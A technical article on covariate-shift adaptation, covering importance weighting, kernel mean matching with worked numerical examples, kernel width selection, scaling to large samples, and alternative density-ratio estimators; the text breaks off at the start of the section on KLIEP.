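# Covariate-shift adaptation: kernel mean matching and related methods for classifiers deployed under changed conditions

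## Covariate shift and the assumptions behind correcting it

Covariate-shift adaptation is a family of statistical methods for classifiers whose inputs in use differ from those in their training data. A classifier takes an input, such as a set of sensor readings or the text of an email, and returns a label, such as "faulty" or "spam". Most training methods assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples, but they often don't. For example, a machine may run under heavier load than it did on the test bench, or a clinic may serve older patients than the hospital that collected the data. The methods use unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to correct for the difference, most often by giving some training examples more weight than others.

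The source is the set of conditions that supplied the labelled training data. The target is the set of conditions in which the classifier goes to work. Each has a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with label y, and this splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The factor p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. Statisticians call an input variable a covariate, so a change in p(x) between source and target while p(y|x) stays the same is called covariate shift.

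### Three ways for conditions to change

Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), has an example about smoking. The input is a person's recent smoking habits and the label is whether that person develops lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, which is a change in p(x). It does not change the risk for someone with a given habit, so p(y|x) stays put. (Storkey sets aside confounding and passive smoking for the sake of the illustration.)

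The joint distribution can also be factorised as p(y)p(x|y), and *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the two factorisations to classify the possible shifts. Label shift, which some authors call prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, suppose a word appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, in both the source and the target. If half of all mail is spam, a message containing that word has a 91% chance of being spam. If only a tenth of mail is spam, the chance is 53%. Label shift therefore generally changes p(y|x), so a method that assumes covariate shift, under which p(y|x) stays fixed, will correct for it wrongly.

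Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). For example, *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) describes an attempt to combine records from private Japanese employment agencies with a government survey, where the label was whether a person's wage rose by more than 10% after a change of job. The paper judges that there were too few attributes for each person to assume that two people with the same recorded attributes had the same chance of a rise in both datasets. It assumes instead that the two probabilities differed by the same factor for everyone, which is a mild concept shift with a convenient form. At the extreme, as Arthur Gretton and colleagues point out in their chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, the two labels of a binary problem could swap, and then no amount of labelled source data would help.

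Storkey connects the choice between these descriptions to the direction of causation. Smoking causes cancer, so a change in how many people smoke does not change how smoking affects the body. In email, the sender's purpose shapes the wording, so the proportion of spam can change while the typical wording of spam and of legitimate email stays the same. The direction of causation is a useful guide when there are no target labels to check against, though real cases are often mixed.

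### The importance-weighting identity

Let f be a classifier and let ℓ(f(x), y) be its loss on one example, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its target risk is the average loss over the target distribution:

$$R_{\text{target}}(f)=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\;p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{target}}(x)\;dy\,dx$$

Under covariate shift p_target(y|x) equals p_source(y|x), so the second can replace the first. Next, multiply and divide by p_source(x):

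$$R_{\text{target}}(f)=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\;p_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}\;p_{\text{source}}(x)\;dy\,dx$$

What remains is an average over the source distribution, with each loss multiplied by a weight:

$$R_{\text{target}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

The quantity w(x) is the importance weight, or density ratio: how much more probable an input is in the target than in the source.

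Weighting source examples by w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x) assumes that p(y|x) is the same in the source and target distributions. If p(y|x) changes, the correct weight is the ratio of the joint distributions, which is w(x) multiplied by p_target(y|x)/p_source(y|x), and the user cannot compute that second factor without target labels. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) states the same condition in terms of the joint densities, whose ratio depends on x alone under covariate shift. Under label shift, the ratio depends on y alone, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains.

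The division requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Without it, some target inputs would have no source examples to weight. The reverse is not required, because source inputs that never occur in the target get a weight of zero.

In practice the user replaces the expectation with an average over n source examples, multiplying each example's loss by its weight. For any fixed classifier, this average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, as Lu and colleagues note. But a classifier trained on those same examples will look better than it is, with or without weights, so an unbiased estimate of its risk needs held-out source data. The learning algorithm can also use the weighted average as a training objective and choose the classifier that minimizes it.

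In this identity, the losses come from labelled source examples and the target enters only through p_target(x), so the user needs only unlabelled inputs from the target. The method therefore belongs to unsupervised domain adaptation, the wider field of adapting a model with labelled source data and only unlabelled target data.

### A fault classifier at two loads

Suppose an engineer trains a fault classifier for a machine on data collected 80% at low load and 20% at high load, but in service the machine spends 30% of its time at low load and 70% at high load. The classifier's error on held-out source data is 5% at low load and 25% at high load. If load is one of the inputs, and the other sensor readings have the same distribution within each load band in service as in training, then the weight depends only on the load band.

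| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target | 30% | 70% |
| Weight | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 |
| Error | 5% | 25% |

The source error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. With the weights, the sum becomes 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 25% = 19%, which is exactly the error the classifier will have in service. Using a log of the machine's load and no labelled target examples, the engineer has learned that the error rate will more than double.

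Weighting the evaluation predicts the new error of 19% but doesn't reduce it. Weighted training might reduce it if the classifier has to compromise between the two loads, for example because it must use the same alarm threshold for both. The weights would then shift the compromise towards high load. If the classifier is already as good as it can be at each load separately, weighted training can't reduce the error.

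Weighting also costs precision. High-load examples now carry 70% of the total weight, and a dataset of 1,000 examples contains only 200 of them. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the weights sum to 800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5 = 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,562.5, so the 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 390. When the weights average 1, the formula reduces to n² divided by the sum of squared weights, the form Gretton and his co-authors derive.

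The figure is a rule of thumb because it accounts for the weights but not for where the errors occur. In this example, the errors are more variable at high load, where the weights are large. The weighted error estimate from 1,000 independent source examples has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, while 390 labelled target examples would give about 2.0, so 390 is a slight overestimate.

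One response is to correct only partly, by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the exponent as a trade-off between the extent of the correction and the extra variance from large ratios. In the load example, an exponent of one half makes the estimate steadier by raising the effective sample size to about 750, but the estimate is then for the wrong mixture, because high-load examples carry only 43% of the weight instead of the 70% they should have.

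### When the two assumptions hold

Whether p(y|x) stays the same depends on what x contains. The load example is covariate shift only if load is one of the inputs. A vibration level that is normal at high load may indicate damage at low load, so if a classifier receives only vibration readings, a change in the mix of loads changes the probability of a fault given the reading, which is concept shift.

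Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, give a medical example. Most women who attend breast screening are middle-aged and have attended in the previous three years. Training data from these women have a skewed range of ages, which is a difference in p(x). They also contain unusually few cancers, because earlier screening has already caught many, which is a difference in p(y|x). If the date of the last screening were among the inputs, some of the difference in p(y|x) might become a difference in p(x), which weights can handle. Recording the variables that differ between source and target and also bear on the label is probably the most practical thing a user can do about the assumption, although every added input makes overlap harder to satisfy.

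When overlap fails, the uncertainty about the target error depends on how much of the target lies outside the source. Suppose the machine in service spends 30% of its time at low load, 60% at high load and 10% in an overload condition that the source data never covered. If the classifier's error is 5% at low load and 25% at high load, those two conditions contribute 0.3 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 16.5 percentage points of error. The overload condition could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the true error is between 16.5% and 26.5%, and reweighting cannot narrow that range.

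Even when source and target overlap, the weights can grow without limit. This happens in the tails when both distributions are normal and the target's is wider, although every input is possible in both. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much of the existing theory avoids this case by assuming either that the weight has an upper bound or that the user knows it exactly.

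Shai Ben-David, a learning theorist who contributed to the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, makes the more basic objection that covariate shift alone is a nearly empty assumption. Suppose the source contains only points with label 1 and the target only points with label 0, with the same labelling rule in both. Covariate shift holds because the rule is the same, but a classifier that always answers 1 is perfect in the source and always wrong in the target.

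Overlap fails in this construction, so it is not a counterexample to the identity, but the user may be unable to tell that overlap has failed. In one of Ben-David's versions, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the label depends on the hundredth decimal digit, so source and target samples look alike to any ordinary test. Nobody expects real labels to behave like that, but the example illustrates an assumption that is not visible in the derivation. With continuous inputs, the same point almost never appears in both samples, so any practical method has to use source examples in place of nearby target inputs. This works only if labels change slowly enough between neighbouring inputs. Ben-David makes this assumption explicit by restricting the possible labelling rules, for instance by assuming that a linear function approximates them well.

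### Origins

Economists studied a harder form of the problem first. In *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, James Heckman (1979) examined regressions on non-random samples and applied his method to a model of women's labour supply. A survey records wages only for women who have jobs. Women whose wage offers are low for their level of schooling are more likely to stay out of work, so the wages in the sample are too high at any given level of schooling. Because selection depends on the outcome as well as the inputs, p(y|x) differs between the sample and the population, and density-ratio weights in x would not correct the bias. Heckman treated the bias as the result of a missing variable, the average error that selection induces. His two-stage method estimates this variable and then adds it to the regression. Storkey notes that if the errors in selection and outcome are independent,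 the bias disappears and Heckman's model becomes a case of simple covariate shift.

The term "covariate shift" came two decades later, in Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira showed that when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels, the density ratio is the best weight as the sample grows. When the model is correct, equal weights are best. He connected the weighting to importance sampling and to an existing practice in survey statistics. In 2009 he wrote that he had come up with the term for the paper's title, and that the paper's main contribution was a criterion for choosing how strongly to weight, rather than the weighting itself.

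Shimodaira's analysis assumes that the two input densities are known or reasonably estimated. Good estimates are hard to get when inputs have many dimensions, and an estimate of p_source(x) that is slightly too close to zero can make the weight enormous. Huang and colleagues argued that estimating two whole densities only to divide one by the other may be unnecessary, and proposed computing the weights of the source examples directly.

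## How kernel mean matching computes weights

Huang and colleagues proposed kernel mean matching (KMM), which gives each source example a weight so that the weighted source sample and the target sample have nearly the same averages, both of the inputs and of a very large collection of functions of the inputs. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) describes KMM as the most popular algorithm for covariate shift and one of the few with end-to-end theoretical guarantees.

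### Averages in feature space

A feature map Φ turns an input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a feature space. For example, let Φ(x) = (x, x²), so that the input 2 becomes the point (2, 4). The average of Φ(x) over a distribution consists of the mean of x and the mean of x². If the source inputs are 0, 1 and 2, their average is (1, 1.67). If the target inputs are 1.5 and 2, their average is (1.75, 3.13). The distance between the two averages, 1.64, crudely measures how much the inputs have changed. Giving more weight to the source input 2 would reduce this distance.

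These two features, the value and its square, cannot distinguish some distributions. A fair coin flip that gives −1 or 1 has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, as does a standard normal distribution, so the distance between their feature averages is zero. More features would separate them, but listing enough features soon becomes impractical when the inputs have dozens of dimensions.

A kernel makes the list unnecessary. It is a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) in some feature space. For the map above, the kernel is xx′ + x²x′², so k(1, 2) = 2 + 4 = 6, which is also the inner product of (1, 1) and (2, 4). Any calculation that needs only inner products can use the kernel and skip the features. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

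$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Here s is the kernel's width. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one width apart, and 0.01 for inputs three widths apart. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but Φ(x) can be pictured as a bell-shaped bump with its peak at x. The average of a sample in feature space is then the average of its bumps, which looks like a smoothed histogram. Such an average, μ = E[Φ(x)], is called the kernel mean embedding of the distribution.

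The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions P and Q is the distance between their kernel mean embeddings. Squaring that distance and multiplying out leaves only inner products, so every term is an average of kernel values:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z)$$

In this formula, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and z and z′ are independent draws from Q. The "maximum" in the name comes from an equivalent definition: the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among all functions in the kernel's space with a norm of at most 1. The norm measures a function's size and roughness. So if a classifier's expected loss is a smooth enough function of the input, a small MMD between the weighted source and the target guarantees that the weighted source loss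 is close to the target loss.

### Why matching the averages recovers the density ratio

Suppose the user knows both distributions exactly. KMM then looks for a weight function β(x) that solves

$$\min_{\beta}\;\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\beta(x)\Phi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\Phi(x)]\,\Big\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta(x)\ge 0,\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\beta(x)]=1$$

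Huang and colleagues showed that this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. They also showed that its solution is the true density ratio w(x) if overlap holds and the kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The Gaussian kernel is universal.

The two constraints make β(x)p_source(x) a probability distribution, and its kernel mean is the weighted source average in the formula. Because of overlap, the density ratio is an allowed choice of β. With that choice, β(x)p_source(x) equals p_target(x), so the two averages are equal and the distance is zero, its minimum. Under a universal kernel, different distributions have different means in feature space, so every solution must satisfy β(x)p_source(x) = p_target(x). Any solution therefore equals the density ratio wherever p_source(x)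 is positive.

With a weaker kernel, different distributions can have the same mean in feature space. For example, the only feature of the linear kernel xx′ is x itself. For the earlier source points 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0, 0.75, 2.25) and (0.375, 0, 2.625) both give a weighted mean of 1.75, which matches the target mean, so the objective has the same value for both.

*Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) restates this result with the same two conditions. *KMM-CP* (2026) applies KMM to conformal prediction, a way of producing sets of labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It instead assumes a characteristic kernel, under which different distributions always have different means, and this property is sufficient for the argument.

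### From two samples to a quadratic program

In practice the user has n source inputs x₁, …, xₙ and m target inputs z₁, …, zₘ. Averages over the samples replace the expectations, and a list of weights β₁, …, βₙ replaces the function β(x). The squared distance becomes

$$\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i\Phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_j\Phi(z_j)\Big\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,l}\beta_i\beta_l\,k(x_i,x_l)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\,k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,l}k(z_j,z_l)$$

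The final sum contains no weights, so it has no effect on the minimum and can go. Multiplying the rest by n²/2 and collecting the kernel values in a matrix K and a vector κ gives the problem in its standard form:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\tfrac12\,\beta^{\top}K\beta-\kappa^{\top}\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\qquad\Big|\sum_i\beta_i-n\Big|\le n\varepsilon$$

| | Definition | What it does |
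|---|---|---|
| K | K_il = k(x_i, x_l), an n-by-n matrix | Makes it costly to put large weights on source examples that resemble one another |
| κ | κ_i = (n/m) Σ_j k(x_i, z_j) | Raises the weight of source examples that have many target inputs nearby |
| B | Upper limit on each weight | Stops a few examples from dominating |
| ε | Tolerance on the average weight | Keeps the average near 1 |

Kernel mean matching gives a source example a large weight when target inputs are dense around it and other source inputs are sparse, as a density ratio would. The objective is convex and quadratic and the constraints are linear, so a standard quadratic programming solver can compute the weights. *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference* (2024) gives the problem in the form such a solver accepts, with a constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix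 K. The constant makes the weights more even by penalizing the sum of their squares, which is the denominator of the effective sample size.

Huang and colleagues set B = 1,000 and ε = (√n − 1)/√n. The tolerance ε is needed because even the true density ratios don't average exactly 1 over a finite sample. If these ratios lie between 0 and B, their average has a standard deviation of at most B/(2√n), so Huang and colleagues conclude that ε should be of the order of B/√n.

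The value the paper actually uses grows with n and approaches 1. With 100 source examples it is 0.9, so the average weight can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9. With 10,000 examples it is 0.99, and the range widens to between 0.01 and 1.99. In practice, the average stays near 1 mostly because of the objective.

The cap of 1,000 on each weight is also loose. Since ε is below 1, the weights sum to less than 2n, so no weight can reach the cap when there are 500 or fewer source examples, as in 13 of the paper's 23 benchmark experiments. A user who wants the cap to limit the variance has to set it much lower, which leaves some mismatch uncorrected.

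### An example with three source points

Take source inputs 0, 1 and 2, target inputs 1.5 and 2, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The matrix K holds the similarities among the source points. Each entry of κ is n/m = 1.5 times the summed similarity of one source point to the two target points:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.607&0.135\\0.607&1&0.607\\0.135&0.607&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\kappa=\begin{pmatrix}0.690\\2.234\\2.824\end{pmatrix}$$

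For instance, the middle entry of κ is 1.5 × (0.882 + 0.607), because the source point 1 is half a kernel width from the target point 1.5 and a full kernel width from the target point 2.

If the weights must sum to exactly 3, the solution is β = (0, 0.75, 2.25). To check it, compute the gradient Kβ − κ, which is the rate at which the objective changes when a source point gains weight:

$$K\beta-\kappa=\begin{pmatrix}0.759\\2.115\\2.705\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.690\\2.234\\2.824\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.069\\-0.119\\-0.119\end{pmatrix}$$

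Because the sum of the weights is fixed, one point can gain weight only if another loses it. Points 1 and 2 have the same gradient, so moving a small amount of weight between them doesn't improve the match. Point 0 has a higher gradient, so moving weight to it would make the match worse, and its weight is already zero, so it can't be reduced. Because the problem is convex, these conditions prove that the solution is optimal.

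The weights can also be understood without the algebra, by dividing the total weight equally between the two target inputs, 2 and 1.5. The half for 2 goes entirely to the source point at 2. The half for 1.5 is split equally between the source points 1 and 2, because 1.5 is halfway between them. The source point 2 therefore gets three quarters of the total weight, and the source point 1 gets one quarter.

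The squared MMD falls from 0.297 with equal weights to 0.010. It doesn't reach zero because no source point lies at 1.5. The effective sample size is 3²/(0.75² + 2.25²) = 1.6, so even in this small example the correction effectively discards almost half of the data.

Changing the settings shows what each constraint contributes. With a cap of B = 2, the weights become (0, 1, 2) and the effective sample size rises to 1.8, but the weighted mean drops to 1.67, below the target mean of 1.75. With the tolerance that Huang and colleagues used, the weights become (0, 0.82, 2.32) and sum to 3.15. Without any constraints, the minimum is at (−0.23, 1.01, 2.24), and the negative weight means that misclassifying that example would lower the training loss. *Adaptive Matching of Kernel Means* (Cheng and You, 2020) gives an explicit formula for this unconstrained version, β = (K + λI)⁻¹κ, where I is the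 identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The formula is convenient, but it can produce negative weights.

### The link to one-class support vector machines

The quadratic program closely resembles one used in novelty detection. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of an unlabelled sample to flag new inputs that fall outside it. It finds the boundary by choosing a coefficient αᵢ for each example to minimize ½α′Kα subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σαᵢ = 1, where ν limits how many examples may fall outside. Multiplying the coefficients by n gives the KMM problem with B = 1/ν, except that the weights must sum to exactly n and there is no linear term in κ. Huang and colleagues pointed out the resemblance, and Gretton, Smola and colleagues discussed it again in their fuller account of the method, *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (2009).

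Without κ, the objective for the three source points penalises putting weight on points that resemble each other. With a cap of at least 1.5, its minimum is therefore at (1.5, 0, 1.5), which puts all the weight on the two least similar points. These are the edges of the source sample, which a novelty detector uses to draw a boundary. Adding κ shifts the weight towards the target inputs and moves the minimum to (0, 0.75, 2.25).

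### Training with the weights

Weighted training multiplies each example's loss by βᵢ, and the details differ between algorithms.

A support vector machine (SVM) looks for a boundary f(x) = 0 that leaves a wide margin between two classes with labels yᵢ = ±1. An example that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side has a positive slack ξᵢ, and a constant C sets the price of slack. The weights change the price for each example:

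$$\min_{\theta,\xi}\;\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2+C\sum_i\beta_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge 0$$

Here θ denotes the parameters of f. In the dual form, which most SVM software solves, every example has a coefficient that measures its influence on the boundary. This coefficient normally lies between 0 and C, but with weights its upper limit becomes βᵢC, so an example with a weight of zero can't influence the boundary.

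Logistic regression minimizes the weighted log loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\beta_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

An example with a weight of 2.25 counts as if it appeared 2.25 times in the data.

Kernel ridge regression minimizes the weighted squared error plus the penalty λ‖θ‖², and has an explicit solution. The prediction is f(x) = Σαᵢk(x, xᵢ), with coefficients

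$$\alpha=\big(K+\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(\beta)^{-1}\big)^{-1}y$$

Ordinary kernel ridge regression adds the same λ to every diagonal entry of K, while the weighted version adds λ/βᵢ. With λ = 0.1, the source point with weight 2.25 gets 0.044 and the one with weight 0.75 gets 0.133, so the fitted curve passes closer to the label of the heavier point. The formula divides by the weights, so the user first has to drop the source point at 0, whose weight is zero.

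Because the tolerance on the sum of the weights is loose, they may sum to, for example, 1.5n. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on an SVM as doubling C, so the user would then train with less regularization than intended. Rescaling the weights to sum to n avoids this.

The K in the ridge formula is the regression's kernel matrix, and its kernel can differ from the one used in the matching step. Huang and colleagues used the same kernel size for both, but thought that separate sizes might have improved their results.

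### Choosing the kernel width

The population result holds for a Gaussian kernel of any width, but with finite samples the width matters a great deal. In the example with source points 0, 1 and 2, widths of 1 and 2 give identical weights. With a width of 0.1, the target input 1.5 is five widths from its nearest source point and has practically no influence. The weights become (0.5, 0.5, 2), so the point at 0 counts as much as the point at 1, although it is much further from the target inputs. By choosing the width, the user therefore decides how close a source example must be to a target input to stand in for it. A single width applies to all the input variables, so their units also matter, and users normally rescale them to similar ranges first.

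There is no obvious criterion for choosing the kernel width. Trying several widths and keeping the one with the lowest MMD is unreliable because the MMD itself depends on the width. With a width of 10, the squared MMD between the unweighted source points and the target is 0.006, which is lower than the 0.010 that the best weights achieve at a width of 1, but only because the wide kernel gives all the points nearly the same score. Miao (2015), in *Adaptive Learning Algorithms for Non-stationary Data*, uses two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 to show that the width that appears best depends on the width used to compute the MMD.

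Cross-validation is the usual way to choose settings in machine learning, but it needs labels, and the target has none. Weighted source labels could replace them, but *Scalable and hyper-parameter-free non-parametric covariate shift adaptation with conditional sampling* (2023) observes that it isn't clear which weights to use when the weights themselves are in question. The search is also slow, since it multiplies the running time by the number of candidate settings and the number of cross-validation folds. Many users instead follow a rule of thumb and set the kernel width to the median distance between pairs of inputs, but Miao finds neither a strong theoretical justification nor practical support for this choice.

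Miao's alternative is to estimate how far the weights are from the true density ratio. The mean squared error of an estimate β̂(x) over the source distribution expands to

$$\int\big(\hat\beta-w\big)^2p_{\text{source}}\,dx=\int\hat\beta^2\,p_{\text{source}}\,dx-2\int\hat\beta\,p_{\text{target}}\,dx+\text{const.}$$

because w(x)p_source(x) = p_target(x). Sample averages can replace both integrals, which gives a score

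$$J=\frac1n\sum_i\hat\beta(x_i)^2-\frac2m\sum_j\hat\beta(z_j)$$

that the user can compute for each width and minimize. The catch is that J needs weights at the target inputs, where KMM supplies none, so Miao fits a regression to the source weights and extrapolates.

That regression is itself subject to covariate shift. Miao argues that its errors matter little because the average weight at target inputs is small compared with the average squared weight at source inputs. For the true density ratio, however, the two averages are equal (both are 2.56 in the earlier example of a machine at two loads), and J counts the target average twice. The argument therefore can't hold for good weights, though it may for bad ones, and the score is probably better at rejecting very poor widths than at choosing among good ones.

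Even so, this method of choosing the kernel width did fairly well in Miao's tests. On three pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions it chose widths of 10, 0.3 and 2.8, so no fixed default would have suited all three. On ten benchmark classification datasets with an artificial shift, it reduced the average error to 66.8% of the unweighted classifier's error, compared with 69.7% for the median rule. It beat the median rule on nine of the ten datasets, mostly by small margins. However, it required solving the quadratic program for 37 candidate widths.

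Any single kernel width may also be a poor compromise if the data are dense in some regions and sparse in others. Miao's thesis includes a locally adaptive version of KMM, designed for novelty detection, that accounts for each example's neighbourhood. It took about as long to run as ordinary KMM. Cheng and You later compared the two methods and found that they performed similarly in most cases.

### Large samples

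The matrix K has n² entries. With 50,000 source examples, it takes 20 gigabytes at standard precision, and the solver has to work with it repeatedly. *Fast and Accurate Importance Weighting for Correcting Sample Bias* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2022) timed KMM on 15 public datasets with a choice of nine kernel widths, and stopped any run that reached 500 seconds. KMM finished on all eight datasets with up to about 46,000 examples, but on none of the seven with more than 50,000.

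*Ensemble Kernel Mean Matching* (Miao, Farahat and Kamel, 2015) divides the target sample into parts, estimates weights for each part separately, and combines them in a weighted sum. This is reasonable because the target distribution is a mixture of the parts' distributions, so its density ratio is the same mixture of their density ratios. In the three-point example, the target input 1.5 alone gives the weights (0, 1.5, 1.5) and the target input 2 alone gives (0, 0, 3). Their average, (0, 0.75, 2.25), is exactly the solution for the two inputs together. In general, the combined weights only approximate the solution for the full target sample, because the constraints can bind differently in each part.

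Splitting the target sample shrinks the table of similarities between source and target, but each part still needs the full n-by-n matrix of similarities among the n source points. Splitting therefore helps most when the target sample is larger than the source sample. A 2016 sampling-based variant by Chandra and colleagues also works on smaller batches. De Mathelin and colleagues note that both approaches save memory but still take a long time in total, because the number of subproblems grows with the data.

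Cheng and You reduce the target sample instead of dividing it. Their method picks a few target inputs at random (50 in their experiments), finds the 100 target inputs with the highest total similarity to them, and runs KMM with only those 100 as the target sample. It repeats this several times, then solves a small quadratic program to determine how much each run counts. In most of their tests, the method estimated the weights more accurately than standard KMM.

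The inputs with the highest total similarity tend to lie in the middle of the target distribution, so the selection under-represents the edges. The paper acknowledges that the resulting averages are inaccurate and need the final combination step. The tests also used at most 500 source examples, too few for the size of K to be a serious problem.

### Weights at new inputs

KMM produces one weight for each of the n source examples, but no function for weighting new ones. To weight new source data, or a held-out source sample for estimating the target error, the user must solve the optimization problem again with those examples included.

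de Mathelin and colleagues dealt with this and with the cost at the same time, by training a neural network to output the weight of any input. At each step the method draws 256 source and 256 target inputs, computes the network's weights for the source inputs, makes them positive and rescales them, and then adjusts the network to reduce the MMD on that batch. The full matrix K never appears. Since similar inputs have similar density ratios, what the network learns from one batch carries over to examples outside it.

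The method also learns the kernel width, adjusting it to increase the MMD while the network tries to decrease it. This avoids the problem with wide kernels, because adjusting the width to decrease the MMD would only hide the mismatch. Increasing the MMD finds the width at which the remaining mismatch is easiest to see.

The network took at most 25 seconds on datasets of up to 500,000 examples. Ordinary KMM finished on eight datasets. Regression models trained with the network's weights had a lower target error than those trained with KMM's weights on six of the eight, the same error on one and a higher error on one. On one of these datasets, the KMM-weighted model's error was eight times that of the unweighted model, possibly because the kernel width was poorly chosen.

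The approach requires choosing a batch size and a number of steps. Small batches give a biased and noisy estimate of the MMD. On one medical imaging dataset, the error was 96% of the unweighted error with batches of 16 and 82% with batches of 1,024. In a synthetic test, the target error slowly rose again after about 100 steps, although the MMD had stopped falling. The authors suspected overfitting, perhaps because the adjustable kernel had become too sensitive to random variation in the sample.

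The original formulation is still used alongside the network. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* presents KMM as a convex quadratic program, and *KMM-CP* solves for one bounded weight per source example. A variant of KMM-CP also excludes target regions that the source hardly covers.

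## Other ways to estimate the weights

Most alternatives to KMM estimate the density ratio as a function of x, so they can weight inputs outside the source sample and usually come with a criterion for tuning. As before, there are n source inputs xᵢ and m target inputs zⱼ.

### Estimating two densities and dividing

The obvious approach is to estimate p_source(x) and p_target(x) separately and divide the second by the first. Kernel density estimation approximates each density by placing a small bump on every example from that distribution and averaging the bumps.

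An error in the source density estimate can distort the weight much more than an equal error in the target estimate, because the source density is the denominator. Suppose that at some input the true densities are 0.010 in the source and 0.020 in the target, so the correct weight is 2. If the source estimate is too low by 0.008, the weight becomes 0.020 / 0.002 = 10. The same error in the target estimate would give a weight of 1.2 or 2.8. Large weights belong to inputs that are rare in the source, where there are the fewest source examples for estimating the density.

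Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues add in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The user can choose each bump width by cross-validation, keeping the width that gives held-out inputs the highest likelihood. But this finds a good width for each density, which may not be good for their ratio.

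A faster version fits a normal distribution to each sample and uses the ratio of the two densities as the weights. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) uses it as the baseline. It needs no tuning, but its accuracy depends on both samples being roughly normal.

### A classifier that separates source from target

Another approach pools the two samples, labels each input "source" or "target", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Let η(x) be its estimated probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' theorem, the odds η(x)/(1 − η(x)) equal the density ratio multiplied by m/n, the ratio of the sample sizes. Solving for the density ratio gives

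$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$$

With 1,000 source inputs, 500 target inputs and η(x) = 0.8, the weight is 2 × 4 = 8. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) points out that any standard probabilistic classifier estimates this ratio, explicitly or implicitly.

The usual choice is logistic regression, which makes the weight an exponential function of the features. The weights are always positive, but they can become very large. They are also sensitive to small errors in high probabilities. With the same sample sizes, η(x) = 0.98 gives a weight of 98 and η(x) = 0.99 gives 198. The classifier therefore needs accurate probabilities, but high classification accuracy is a bad sign. If it separates the two samples perfectly, they don't overlap, and the weights go to zero or infinity.

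Tuning is easy because every input has a known label, "source" or "target", so ordinary cross-validation works without any of the target's real labels.

### KLIEP

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits the ratio directly. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced it in a conference paper, *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They model the weight as a sum of Gaussian kernels with non-negative coefficients:

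$$\hat w(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{b}a_l\,k(x,c_l),\qquad a_l\ge 0$$

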